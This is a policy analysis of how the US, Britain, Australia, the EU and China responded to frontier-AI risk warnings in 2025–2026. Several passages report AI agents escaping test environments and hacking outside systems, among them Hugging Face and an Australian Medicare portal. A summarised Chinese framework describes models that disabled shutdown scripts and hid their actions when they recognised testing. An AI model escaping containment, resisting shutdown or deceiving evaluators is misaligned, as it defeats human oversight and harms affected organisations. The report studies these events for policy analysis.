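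The British and American decisions also had less in common than they seemed to. Britain said the Paris declaration was too vague on global governance and too weak on national security, which wasn't Vance's complaint. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the institute's new name better reflected its work on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks. The institute would stop working on bias and freedom of speech, which had little to do with catastrophic risk. The American institute's new task was to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

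### Where the pressure came from

The dates rule out DeepSeek as the main cause. Trump revoked Biden's order on the day R1 came out, Starmer had launched his growth plan a week earlier, and France had been planning its "action" summit since well before Trump's election. DeepSeek gave a very good argument to people who had already started to move faster.

Pressure from the Trump administration is a better candidate. Within weeks of taking office, Trump called European fines on American technology companies "a form of taxation" and signed an order threatening tariffs against foreign rules that he thought discriminated against them. His administration also lobbied against the AI Act. Kraus suggests that leaders trying to calm relations with Washington became more hesitant to push AI policies that Trump disliked. For Britain or Canada this pressure is foreign, but it began with an American election,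 so it doesn't show that domestic politics is unimportant.

It also can't explain France, which had changed its position a year before Trump won. France had proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models, then joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules on them about 18 months later. In between, ChatGPT came out and Mistral raised €105 million. Kraus thinks growing evidence of AI's profitability helped change several governments' positions. If so, the common cause was that AI had started to make money, which influenced governments through industry in each country.

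### The race argument

The usual case against restraint is that if one country slows its companies down, its rival won't, so the rival gets the most powerful AI first and the world is no safer. A government that accepts this argument should resist regulation whatever its voters or officials think.

American politicians have used the argument most openly. At an event in July 2025 called "Winning the AI Race", Trump promised to add as much electrical capacity as China and signed an order to speed up permits for data centres.

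France's rivals included America as well as China. The organisers of the Paris summit hoped to make Europe a credible contender in an industry that those two countries dominated, according to Dayton Daily News' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). France had already referred to "the global race of AI" in a 2023 paper with Germany and Italy.

Peter Kyle cited DeepSeek more mildly, as a sign of how sudden and unpredictable innovation can be (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). Ten days later the government told Parliament that it wanted to build one of the world's biggest clusters of AI innovation, and that it could not do so without mitigating the risks (UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute*, 2025). So in Britain the wish to compete became a reason to keep testing models, though not to regulate them.

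Officials have also used the same rivalry to justify controls. In the Paris speech, reproduced in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance also promised to stop hostile powers from stealing and weaponising American AI. Biden had cited China when he restricted chip exports. In May 2026 Pentagon officials reportedly cited China as a reason for tighter limits on models like Mythos, while Sacks cited it as a reason to avoid even a voluntary review. Since officials cite the rivalry both to remove rules and to impose them, it can't be used to predict which a government will do.

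Suppose a government thinks that letting its companies race would bring an advantage worth 10, but would add a probability *p* of a disaster that does 500 worth of harm on the same scale. Racing is worthwhile only if *p* is below 10/500, or 2 per cent. A president who puts *p* at 1 per cent would race, while one who puts it at 5 per cent would hold back, even though they face the same rival. The example leaves out a lot, including how the rival responds. But a frontier-risk warning is mostly an attempt to change someone's estimate of *p*, and whether it succeeds depends on who is in office and whom they trust.

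Rivalry with China also can't by itself explain when US policy changed. China was as much of a competitor in June 2026 as in June 2025, yet the Trump administration went from defending American AI against regulation to pulling two American models off the market.

### Focusing events and policy windows

A sudden event is a more promising explanation for a sudden change. The standard account comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who based *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) on 247 interviews with people working on American health and transport policy. Kingdon described three streams that run mostly independently. Officials notice problems, specialists develop proposals (often years before anyone wants them), and the political mood changes with elections and campaigns. When the three come together, a policy window opens, and advocates present a proposal they already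 favoured as the answer to whatever has just gone wrong. Kingdon also found that a crisis rarely puts a subject on the agenda by itself. It usually has to confirm a worry that people already had.

Thomas Birkland made part of this view easier to test in *After Disaster* (1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. The last condition matters because it leaves officials no chance to deal with the problem quietly.

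The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 is a good example of an event ending a political deadlock. Congress had argued about oil-spill liability for some 14 years, and one of the main obstacles was whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. Seventeen months after the spill, President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act, which left the state laws in place. Most of the act came from earlier bills, but the spill made the dispute over state laws too embarrassing to continue. Federal AI bills have stalled over much the same question of whether to override state laws.

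Commentators disagreed about whether AI would ever produce such an event. Whittlestone advised keeping proposals ready because an AI failure or a startling new capability might revive political interest. Leicht was more doubtful in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*. Nuclear power lost political support after the accident at Three Mile Island, but Leicht argued that AI "could go well up until it goes really badly", so the first real accident might be a catastrophe. By that reasoning, advocates who waited for such an event were taking a large risk.

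### The incidents of summer 2026

Events in July 2026 were closer to what Whittlestone expected. An AI agent that OpenAI was evaluating internally got out of its test environment and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists these events in order alongside what Congress and the White House did that month.

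In September, the Australian government learned that on 18 June an OpenAI agent had got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system. OpenAI said it had found out only in August and that no private information was compromised.

Measures followed quickly, but several of them had been on their way already.

| Measure | Date in 2026 | Was it under way before the incident came out? |
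|---|---|---|
| US Treasury clearinghouse for software flaws | 14 July | Yes, the June executive order required it |
| Secure AI Development Act, US Senate | 21 July | Very probably, as part of a package of bills |
| FRONTIER Act, US House | 23 July | Yes, it grew out of a June draft |
| AI Kill Switch Act, US House | 23 July | Unclear |
| EU enforcement of rules on general-purpose models | 2 August | Yes, legislators set the date in 2024 |
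| Plan for an Australian AI safety regulator | 10 November | Partly, a July plan promised AI standards |

The incident can have affected only the timing or publicity of most bills introduced in the week after OpenAI disclosed it, so counting those bills would overstate its effect on legislation. Even the idea of a new federal watchdog predated the disclosure. Bloomberg reported on 17 July, four days earlier, that the administration was considering one.

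The AI Kill Switch Act has the closest link to the intrusion. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI's admission. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in an emergency. A company that defied such an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

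Yet the bill would probably not have covered the incident that brought it into the news. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it applies to systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. The intrusion began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. Kingdon would expect roughly this kind of mismatch when someone attaches an available proposal to a new problem. Lieu wanted the bill passed before that Congress ended, but in late November it was still in committee, even though House Democrats had just elected him to their fourth-highest post.

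People used the same intrusion to argue both for a shutdown power and for fewer restrictions. Hugging Face had contained the attack with the help of a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Nvidia and its partners cited this as evidence that defenders need open models, while the Trump administration was reportedly considering banning the Chinese ones.

### Why Australia went further

Australia is the best case for the power of events, because its government had received a warning first. An advisory from its cyber-security agency said that frontier AI was cutting the time attackers need to exploit a flaw from days to hours. The advisory led to guidance for departments on patching and replacing old systems, according to Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks*. In July the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced national standards for AI, but his *AI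 in Australia's interests* is mainly about data centres' power and water use and about artists' copyright. It mentions safety mostly as something to address later.

Seven weeks after the Medicare breach became public, Albanese announced a regulator for frontier AI. Companies would have to keep their models secure at every stage, manage serious risks, and quickly tell the government about "misaligned behavior", meaning conduct that their developers didn't intend. Financial penalties would apply, but the government hadn't yet set them, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The plan went further than the prime minister's own department (PM&C) had recommended after reviewing the breach. The third recommendation in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* was only that the government "consider"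 mandatory reporting.

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese called the breach's direct implications "minor" but said that a similar failure elsewhere might be more serious. The breach was probably politically powerful because of its victim. An American company's agent had entered a government website, and nobody told the government for weeks after the company knew. Under Birkland's definition, the focusing event was the disclosure in September rather than the intrusion in June. A company can therefore partly control when a focusing event happens, since in this case only OpenAI could have revealed the breach earlier.

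Domestic politics still had a large influence on Australia's response. The country already had standards in preparation, an AI safety institute to carry out the tests, and a record of defying American objections to its technology laws, including a ban on social media for children under 16. Henry Fraser, a technology lawyer quoted in The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026), thought the government either did not expect a backlash from Washington or had decided that local opinion favoured acting anyway. If the second explanation is right, voters at home counted for more than pressure from abroad, contrary to this view.

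Elsewhere, American legislators responded to the summer's incidents by introducing bills but did not vote on them, the EU kept its timetable, and a British minister defended voluntary testing. The comparison with Australia isn't completely fair, because neither Britain nor the EU had a known breach of a government system like Australia's. But the US government had much more reason than the Australian government to respond to an attack by one American company on another, and only the Australian government promised a regulator for frontier AI in response.

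### Events open the window, politics chooses

Kingdon's model suggests a way to combine the two positions, in which events determine when governments act and domestic politics determines what they do. The Trump administration's change of course in 2026 fits this account well. Rinehart quotes a national security acquaintance who said that "No one cared about AI until Mythos". The administration's response then depended on who could reach Trump and which old statute was available. The Australian case also fits, because a breach turned a plan about data centres into one about frontier safety.

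The combined position is too easy to agree with. Something alarming happens in AI nearly every month, so anyone can find an event shortly before any measure. When nothing follows an event, a defender can say that the politics wasn't ready. Testing the idea is worthwhile only if researchers choose the events in advance, by a rule such as Birkland's, and look for cases that would count against it.

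California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both binding, became law during the international turn away from safety, without any accident comparable to those of 2026. Defenders of the view could cite ChatGPT's release as the trigger, but it was almost three years old by then. The two laws are a real problem for the claim that events decide when binding rules pass, at least for fairly mild laws that the big developers could accept. A strict law passed without a triggering event would be stronger evidence against the claim, but nobody has passed one yet.

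The claim that domestic politics determines which measure a government adopts, though not when, would fail if governments with different parties and institutions adopted the same measure after the same event. That didn't happen in 2026, but the events so far have done limited harm, and a disaster might leave governments much less room to differ.

Australia should provide an early test of this view, since its government expects to legislate in 2027. If the law contains the regulator, the penalties and the duty to report misaligned behaviour, the breach will have changed what the country does. If those parts are cut back during drafting but the rules on power, water and copyright remain, the July plan, which the breach seemed to overtake, will have been the better guide to the law.

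## Whether the explanations hold in China

Political scientists developed most of these explanations by studying democracies, where voters can remove a government and companies can fight a bill in public. In China the Communist Party picks the government, controls the press and publishes no record of lobbying. The Chinese government has still responded to some warnings about frontier AI. An explanation that holds in both China and the United States probably doesn't depend on elections.

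The comparison is harder because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). A rule about AI *anquan* may be about a model that escapes human control, a hacker, or a forged video of a Party leader.

### The path a warning takes

Warnings often enter the Chinese system through scientists with good official connections. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award in computer science, and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University have signed joint statements with Western scientists. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes one from Beijing that set "red lines" against AI that copies itself or deceives regulators. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, runs an institute for AI safety in Beijing. In January 2026 the Party's main newspaper, *People's Daily*,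 published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng, 2026), a conversation about superintelligence between Zeng and one of the newspaper's commentators.

Some advisers also hold official posts. Xue Lan heads Tsinghua's institute for AI governance and chairs the national expert committee on the subject, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a guide to the Chinese and American bodies involved. The foreign ministry, which has few technical staff, depends heavily on such advisers.

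A warning has to pass through one of several separate chains of command to reach Xi Jinping. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits on the Party commission above the internet regulator, so Asia Society expects that regulator's threat assessments to move up quickly. Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier, oversees science and economic planning. An official who describes AI as a threat to order will therefore probably reach different people from one who describes it as a source of growth.

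A speech by Xi or a Party resolution sets the wording that officials use. A standards committee can turn that wording into voluntary guidance fairly quickly. Ministries can issue binding measures, but a national law needs a vote of the legislature, usually on a draft from the State Council (China's cabinet).

The table draws on Asia Society and Lee.

| Body | What it controls | What it has done about AI risk |
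|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Online content, algorithms, data security; clears generative AI services | Supervises the committee behind the national safety framework |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy, technical standards | Co-issued rules on labelling AI-generated content |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Economic planning, investment, computing infrastructure | Announced faster work on an AI law |
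| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research policy and funding | Co-issued trial rules on ethics review |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | International talks | Led the Chinese side at talks with the US in May 2024 |
| Ministry of State Security | Intelligence, political security | Its minister published an essay on six kinds of AI risk |
| Ministry of Public Security | Cybercrime, company network security | Looks for security flaws that AI creates |
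| People's Liberation Army | Military use | Tracks commercial breakthroughs for military users |

### Expertise without authority

None of these bodies both specialises in testing frontier models and has the authority to act on the results in every relevant area. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap". China's nearest counterpart to the British and American institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. It is a network of existing institutions and does not test models itself, but some of its members do, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

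The CAC, by contrast, can keep a model off the Chinese market, but Wang Zhiwei, an official at its technical centre, said in September 2026 that China still lacked routine professional testing of models' safeguards (quoted in CCTV News, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026).

The United States has a similar gap. CAISI knows the most about testing frontier models but can't block a release. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job, because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations temporarily. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since 2024, but no American agency clearly has the authority to decide whether a model can be released.

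China has not closed this gap, though a one-party state could in theory do so with a single order. The reason may be that Xi has divided responsibility for AI among several senior leaders rather than giving it all to one.

### What China has done since 2023

China's binding AI rules mostly protect information control and social order. Its measures on frontier risk have mostly been voluntary.

| Date | Measure | Force | Main concern |
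|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Interim measures on generative AI services | Binding | Forbidden content |
| July 2024 | Resolution of the Party's third plenum | Instruction to officials | Online content; public safety |
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | Voluntary | Model defects and misuse |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session on AI | Instruction to officials | Self-reliance; keeping AI controllable |
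| September 2025 | Labelling rules take effect | Binding | Deepfakes |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | Voluntary | More on weapons and loss of control |
| January 2026 | Amended Cybersecurity Law takes effect | Binding, but one general article on AI | Research, ethics and risk monitoring |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | Voluntary | Agents, deception, self-improvement |
| November 2026 | NDRC announcement | Promise of a law | Safety standards for AI's whole life cycle |

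The CAC published its first draft of the generative AI rules in April 2023, before the best-known statement on extinction. The final version requires providers to uphold "core socialist values". A service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people also needs a security assessment, and its provider must register the algorithm. The rules would be step 4 on the uptake scale if a frontier-risk warning had caused them, but there is little sign that one did. They may still matter for frontier risk, since a regulator that already clears models before public release could add a test for dangerous abilities without building a new system.

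In July 2024, the Party's Central Committee resolved to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", in the translation quoted by Siddiqui and colleagues. The sentence is in a passage on public safety that also covers food, medicines and biosecurity. A separate passage, on managing online opinion, deals with generative AI. Because the resolution separates these two concerns, it is easier to interpret than most later documents.

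On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen or so leaders, held a study session on AI with a lecture by the computer scientist Zheng Nanning. Xi spoke mainly about self-reliance in chips and software and about putting AI to use. He also said that AI brought unprecedented risks, and called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Officials have repeated that list since. It appears almost word for word in the framework of September 2026 and in the *Qiushi* essay two months later, and both add that AI must always remain under human control.

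The general AI law has moved much more slowly. The State Council included a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not for 2025. In March 2026 the justice minister promised faster research on AI legislation. On 31 July an NDRC spokesman promised faster work on an AI Law, according to IT Home's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). On 3 November another NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, promised to speed up "basic, comprehensive" legislation. China still had no national AI law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

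Phoenix's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) reports that under the law Wang announced, developers would be expected to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, while transition periods and regulatory sandboxes (controlled trials under lighter rules) would reduce the burden on them. But Wang gave no date and published no draft, so it's impossible to say whether the law will seriously address frontier risk.

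### How one document mixes the two

The clearest example of the mixture is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, wrote the framework under the CAC's guidance with help from research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

The first version, in 2024, treated loss of control as a future possibility, but Version 3.0 treats parts of it as already happening. In the preface, TC260 warns that AI has begun to show self-accelerating, recursive improvement, and that its speed and direction may exceed what humans can foresee and control. A box describes models that changed or disabled shutdown scripts to keep working. Other models recognised that they were being tested and hid what they had done, or broke out of the test into real outside systems. TC260 attributes these cases to industry reports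 and names no company, although the breakout closely resembles OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face.

TC260 lists this behaviour under "inherent safety risks". Under the same heading, it lists attackers who trick a model into producing "illegal information", which in China includes a lot of political speech. It also lists export controls by "individual countries", because they could cut off the supply of chips. In its principles, TC260 calls innovation the "first priority".

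One way to separate these is to ask whether a measure would still make sense if AI never became more capable than it was in 2023. Filtering political speech and securing the chip supply would, but testing whether a model hides its abilities from examiners would make much less sense. By that standard, a substantial part of the framework is a response to frontier-risk warnings, but very little of the 2023 rules is.

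The framework is also not entirely voluntary in practice. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in CCTV News' *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), said that it isn't mandatory law but gives regulators a yardstick for judging companies. A Chinese developer that needs the CAC's approval has good reason to take it seriously. The framework is therefore at about step 3 on the uptake scale, though it puts more pressure on companies than the voluntary commitments signed in Seoul.

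### Concern, diplomacy or cover for growth

The strongest official language on AI risk so far appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and might even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, though others may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

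Much of the rest of the essay supports the sceptics. The warning about survival takes up one sentence, at the end of a passage on deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan then criticises "individual countries" for repeated export controls, and proposes starting cooperation in less sensitive areas such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Cooperation in these areas would do little about a model that escapes control. The essay also appeared three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, where AI was on the agenda.

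So the warning may have been diplomacy, meant to make China look responsible and American export controls look reckless. Lee's report that the foreign ministry dismissed a coordinated slowdown as "fearmongering" when Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed one in September 2026 fits this reading. But Party officials read *Qiushi* for the correct line, and a warning meant only for foreigners wouldn't need to appear there in Chinese. Siddiqui and colleagues also found concern about AI risk in texts for domestic readers. They compared 44 Chinese and American documents, excluding international declarations, and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. However, many of those categories, such as transparency and reliability, were fairly ordinary, and the documents date from April 2024 or earlier.

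Others think that talk of safety mainly helps win support for a policy of growth. In *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), the state-run *Global Times* presents domestic strength as the foundation of good governance. Its first example is the release of Kimi K3, then the world's largest open-source model. Yet TC260 warned a month later that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that its developer can't fix every copy. A government that worried mainly about loss of control would probably have been less pleased with the release.

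The fear may also be sincere but focused on social unrest. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, began his essay that September with hostile forces using fake audio and video to stir up unrest. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion article, describes Beijing's more immediate fear as people using AI to tear society apart. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that officials might respond to a rogue system by shutting it down and arresting those responsible. But the framework gives them a reason to doubt that they could shut it down, because it includes a case of models that disabled their own shutdown.

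The best test of whether Chinese leaders are sincere about AI risk comes from climate policy. Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, argues that they believe climate change is dangerous, because a country worried only about energy security wouldn't work so hard to give up coal, which it has in abundance. The equivalent for AI would be a measure that slows China's growth and makes sense only if frontier risk is real, such as delaying a leading model because it failed a test for deception. There is no public example. That doesn't prove the concern is insincere, since Chan dates China's turn on climate to the late 2000s, long after scientists began their warnings. But at present, Chinese officials express much more concern about AI risk than their policies reflect.

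### Testing the explanations

**Leaders' beliefs.** Xi was in charge throughout, so China offers no comparison between leaders. TC260 opened the framework with a sentence taken almost word for word from his July 2026 speech, and Qing Yuan quotes the same sentence. This shows that officials follow Xi's language, but it is little evidence of what he believes. Elizabeth Saunders's method of looking at staff, budgets and new bodies is more informative. By that measure, Xi has evidently invested much more in spreading AI than in containing it. China's official "AI+" programme aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and similar products by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, while no state agency has the job of testing frontier models.

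Bureaucratic politics fits China's record best. The security minister worried about political security, the internet regulator wrote rules about content, and the planning agency promised a law that would include sandboxes. No ministry is mainly responsible for loss of control, and the government has dealt with it mostly through a voluntary document. The theory does not easily explain why a committee under the internet regulator wrote such a full account of loss of control. The committee may have done so because a longer list of risks widens the regulator's responsibilities, or because the experts it invited cared about the subject.

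**Firms.** Chinese companies can't fund a super PAC, but they help write standards. The final 2023 rules were softer than the draft and exempted models not offered to the public, which may reflect the influence of companies or of ministries that wanted growth. Otherwise, the government seems to have more power than the companies. Lee argues that the most immediate constraint on Chinese developers is the fear of breaking content rules. Lee also says that DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu, another leading developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". This comes close to the self-improvement TC260 warned about, and none of the measures above clearly forbids it.

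**The public.** Chinese leaders don't have to worry about losing an election over AI, and in the seven-country survey China was the only country without a significant preference for safety over innovation. The Party does fear unrest, which gives the public some indirect influence. That fear helps explain the rules on fake videos and Wang's promise to monitor AI's effect on jobs. It doesn't explain the concern about loss of control, since there seem to be no protests about that in China. State media also partly decide which warnings people hear, so if the public becomes more worried, that may result from official policy as much as influence it. In September, the *Global Times* relayed Anthropic researchers' fear that AI could destroy humanity within the decade, in a report translated in Cowhig's *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026). A state-run youth newspaper's website later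 reprinted The Paper's *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026), an interview with a foreign expert about a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe.

**Rivalry and events.** A Chinese official text mentioned the July 2026 incidents at American laboratories within two months. Wang also mentioned this year's safety incidents when he announced the law, and pointed out that a Chinese model had helped to deal with one of them (Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026)). But the justice minister had already promised in March to speed up work on AI legislation, so the incidents can at most have sped it up further. Rivalry explains China's refusal to slow down quite well, as it does in Western capitals, but it explains particular measures less well. Specialists writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* couldn't tell whether talk of restricting foreign access to Chinese models came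 from concern about safety or from fear that know-how would leak.

China also bears on the argument about veto players, because the Party leadership could pass an AI law whenever it agreed on one, but hasn't done so in more than three years. As in Britain, the delay seems to come from leaders who haven't decided what they want, or who want growth more than a law.

### What outsiders can't see

These judgements rest on much thinner evidence than the American ones. When the White House argued over its executive order, reporters had leaked drafts and officials willing to talk anonymously. For China, outsiders mostly compare the wording of successive published documents. These show that TC260 moved loss of control from a future risk to a present one, but not who asked for the change, who objected, or what Xi's advisers told him.

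Self-censorship also hides some of what Chinese researchers think. In September a DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, wrote a widely read blog post about whether AI would lead to communism or to rule by a few technology companies. According to the translation in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026), he broke off his description of communism because he worried that the censors wouldn't pass it. If researchers are this careful in a personal blog, the published warnings of Chinese scientists probably understate the range of their views. There is little public record even of meetings between leaders. Trump said in November that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but China's short account of their meeting adds little detail.

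Some useful evidence should become public anyway. Asia Society is watching whether Zeng Yi joins the Chinese team for talks with the United States. His inclusion would suggest that Beijing wants to discuss the risks themselves. China's legislature also normally publishes draft laws for comment. A draft that required developers to test models for deception and loss of control before release, and named an agency to check the results, would be hard to explain as diplomacy. If a draft covers only content, data and labelling, the frontier-risk passages in the framework and in *Qiushi* will look much less important.

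## One set of warnings, three governments: July to December 2026

China differs from the democracies in so many ways that almost any of them could explain a difference in AI policy. The American, British and European governments can be compared more closely in the second half of 2026, when all three heard the same warnings at the same time. From July, employees and then heads of the leading AI companies warned publicly that AI was starting to speed up its own development.

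### What the companies asked for

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They added that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone, and that nobody had the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not yet ask anyone to use the tools, so a government could have agreed without giving up much.

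The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and news stories were still repeating that figure in September. By 30 July it had 1,273 verified names, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI added in a company statement, which thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that the world might at some point need to pace AI's progress.

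The September call went further. On 12 September, a few days after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI could soon kill everyone, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow down now. His first reason was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build the next generation. His second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

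Amodei had thought the 2023 call for a pause made little sense, because researchers could not learn much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then. He now believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and he proposed three steps.

| Step | What companies would do | What governments would do |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Give outside testers ongoing access like an employee's | Require every frontier company to do so |
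| Coordination among democracies | Agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress | Remove the legal obstacles |
| Global coordination | | Negotiate with authoritarian governments and work out how to verify compliance |

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic. He also said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's stock-market listing until at least 2027. Elon Musk said he shared Amodei's concerns, but this did not commit him to any action.

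The second step raised a legal problem, because rival companies that agree to hold back their products may be breaking competition law, even if their motive is safety. Amodei therefore asked Washington to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation, in particular by granting an antitrust waiver (quoted in Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. Within about a week, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company for allegedly agreeing to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes how they built their complaint from the companies' own public statements.

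### Trump's answer

President Trump had already dismissed fears of extinction on 10 September, according to Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026). The day after Amodei's essay appeared, reporters asked Trump about it at his golf resort in Ireland. He said the United States led China and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI, wins". He accepted that guardrails were possible, but said "negative forces" were raising dangers that wouldn't happen (MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026)).

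Trump said much the same for the rest of the month. On 14 September he said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). On 22 September he told the UN that he would encourage AI rather than rein it in (Stan, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, 2026).

His allies were more specific. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium, saying it would let China overtake the United States, and wanted companies to take the lead on safety. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He thought they were partly trying to protect themselves from lawsuits over a damaging cyber-attack.

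On 29 September, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

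The accord is a voluntary arrangement with no legal force, which puts it at step 3 on the uptake scale. It provides for outside evaluators, the first step Amodei had asked for, but he had wanted governments to make them compulsory. The companies could have carried out this part of their request without Trump.

By the day after the signing, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026) describes the commission's powers in the investigation. The investigation could lead to enforcement, but it doesn't belong on the scale until the commission acts on its findings.

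Trump responded inconsistently to the third step. During Xi Jinping's visit in September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Days later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). On 6 November, three days after Trump's party lost control of Congress, the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported that he fully supported developing superintelligence in the United States (*Трамп заявил, что полностью поддерживает развитие "сверхинтеллекта" в США*, 2026).

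### Britain's answer

The British government was reorganising its work on AI when the warnings came. Andy Burnham had abolished the science and technology department soon after taking office, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, now worked partly from the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. Abolishing the department was not a response to any warning, so this report does not rate it on the scale. The change could have made AI less of a priority, but Burnham also gave Narayan a seat at the cabinet table.

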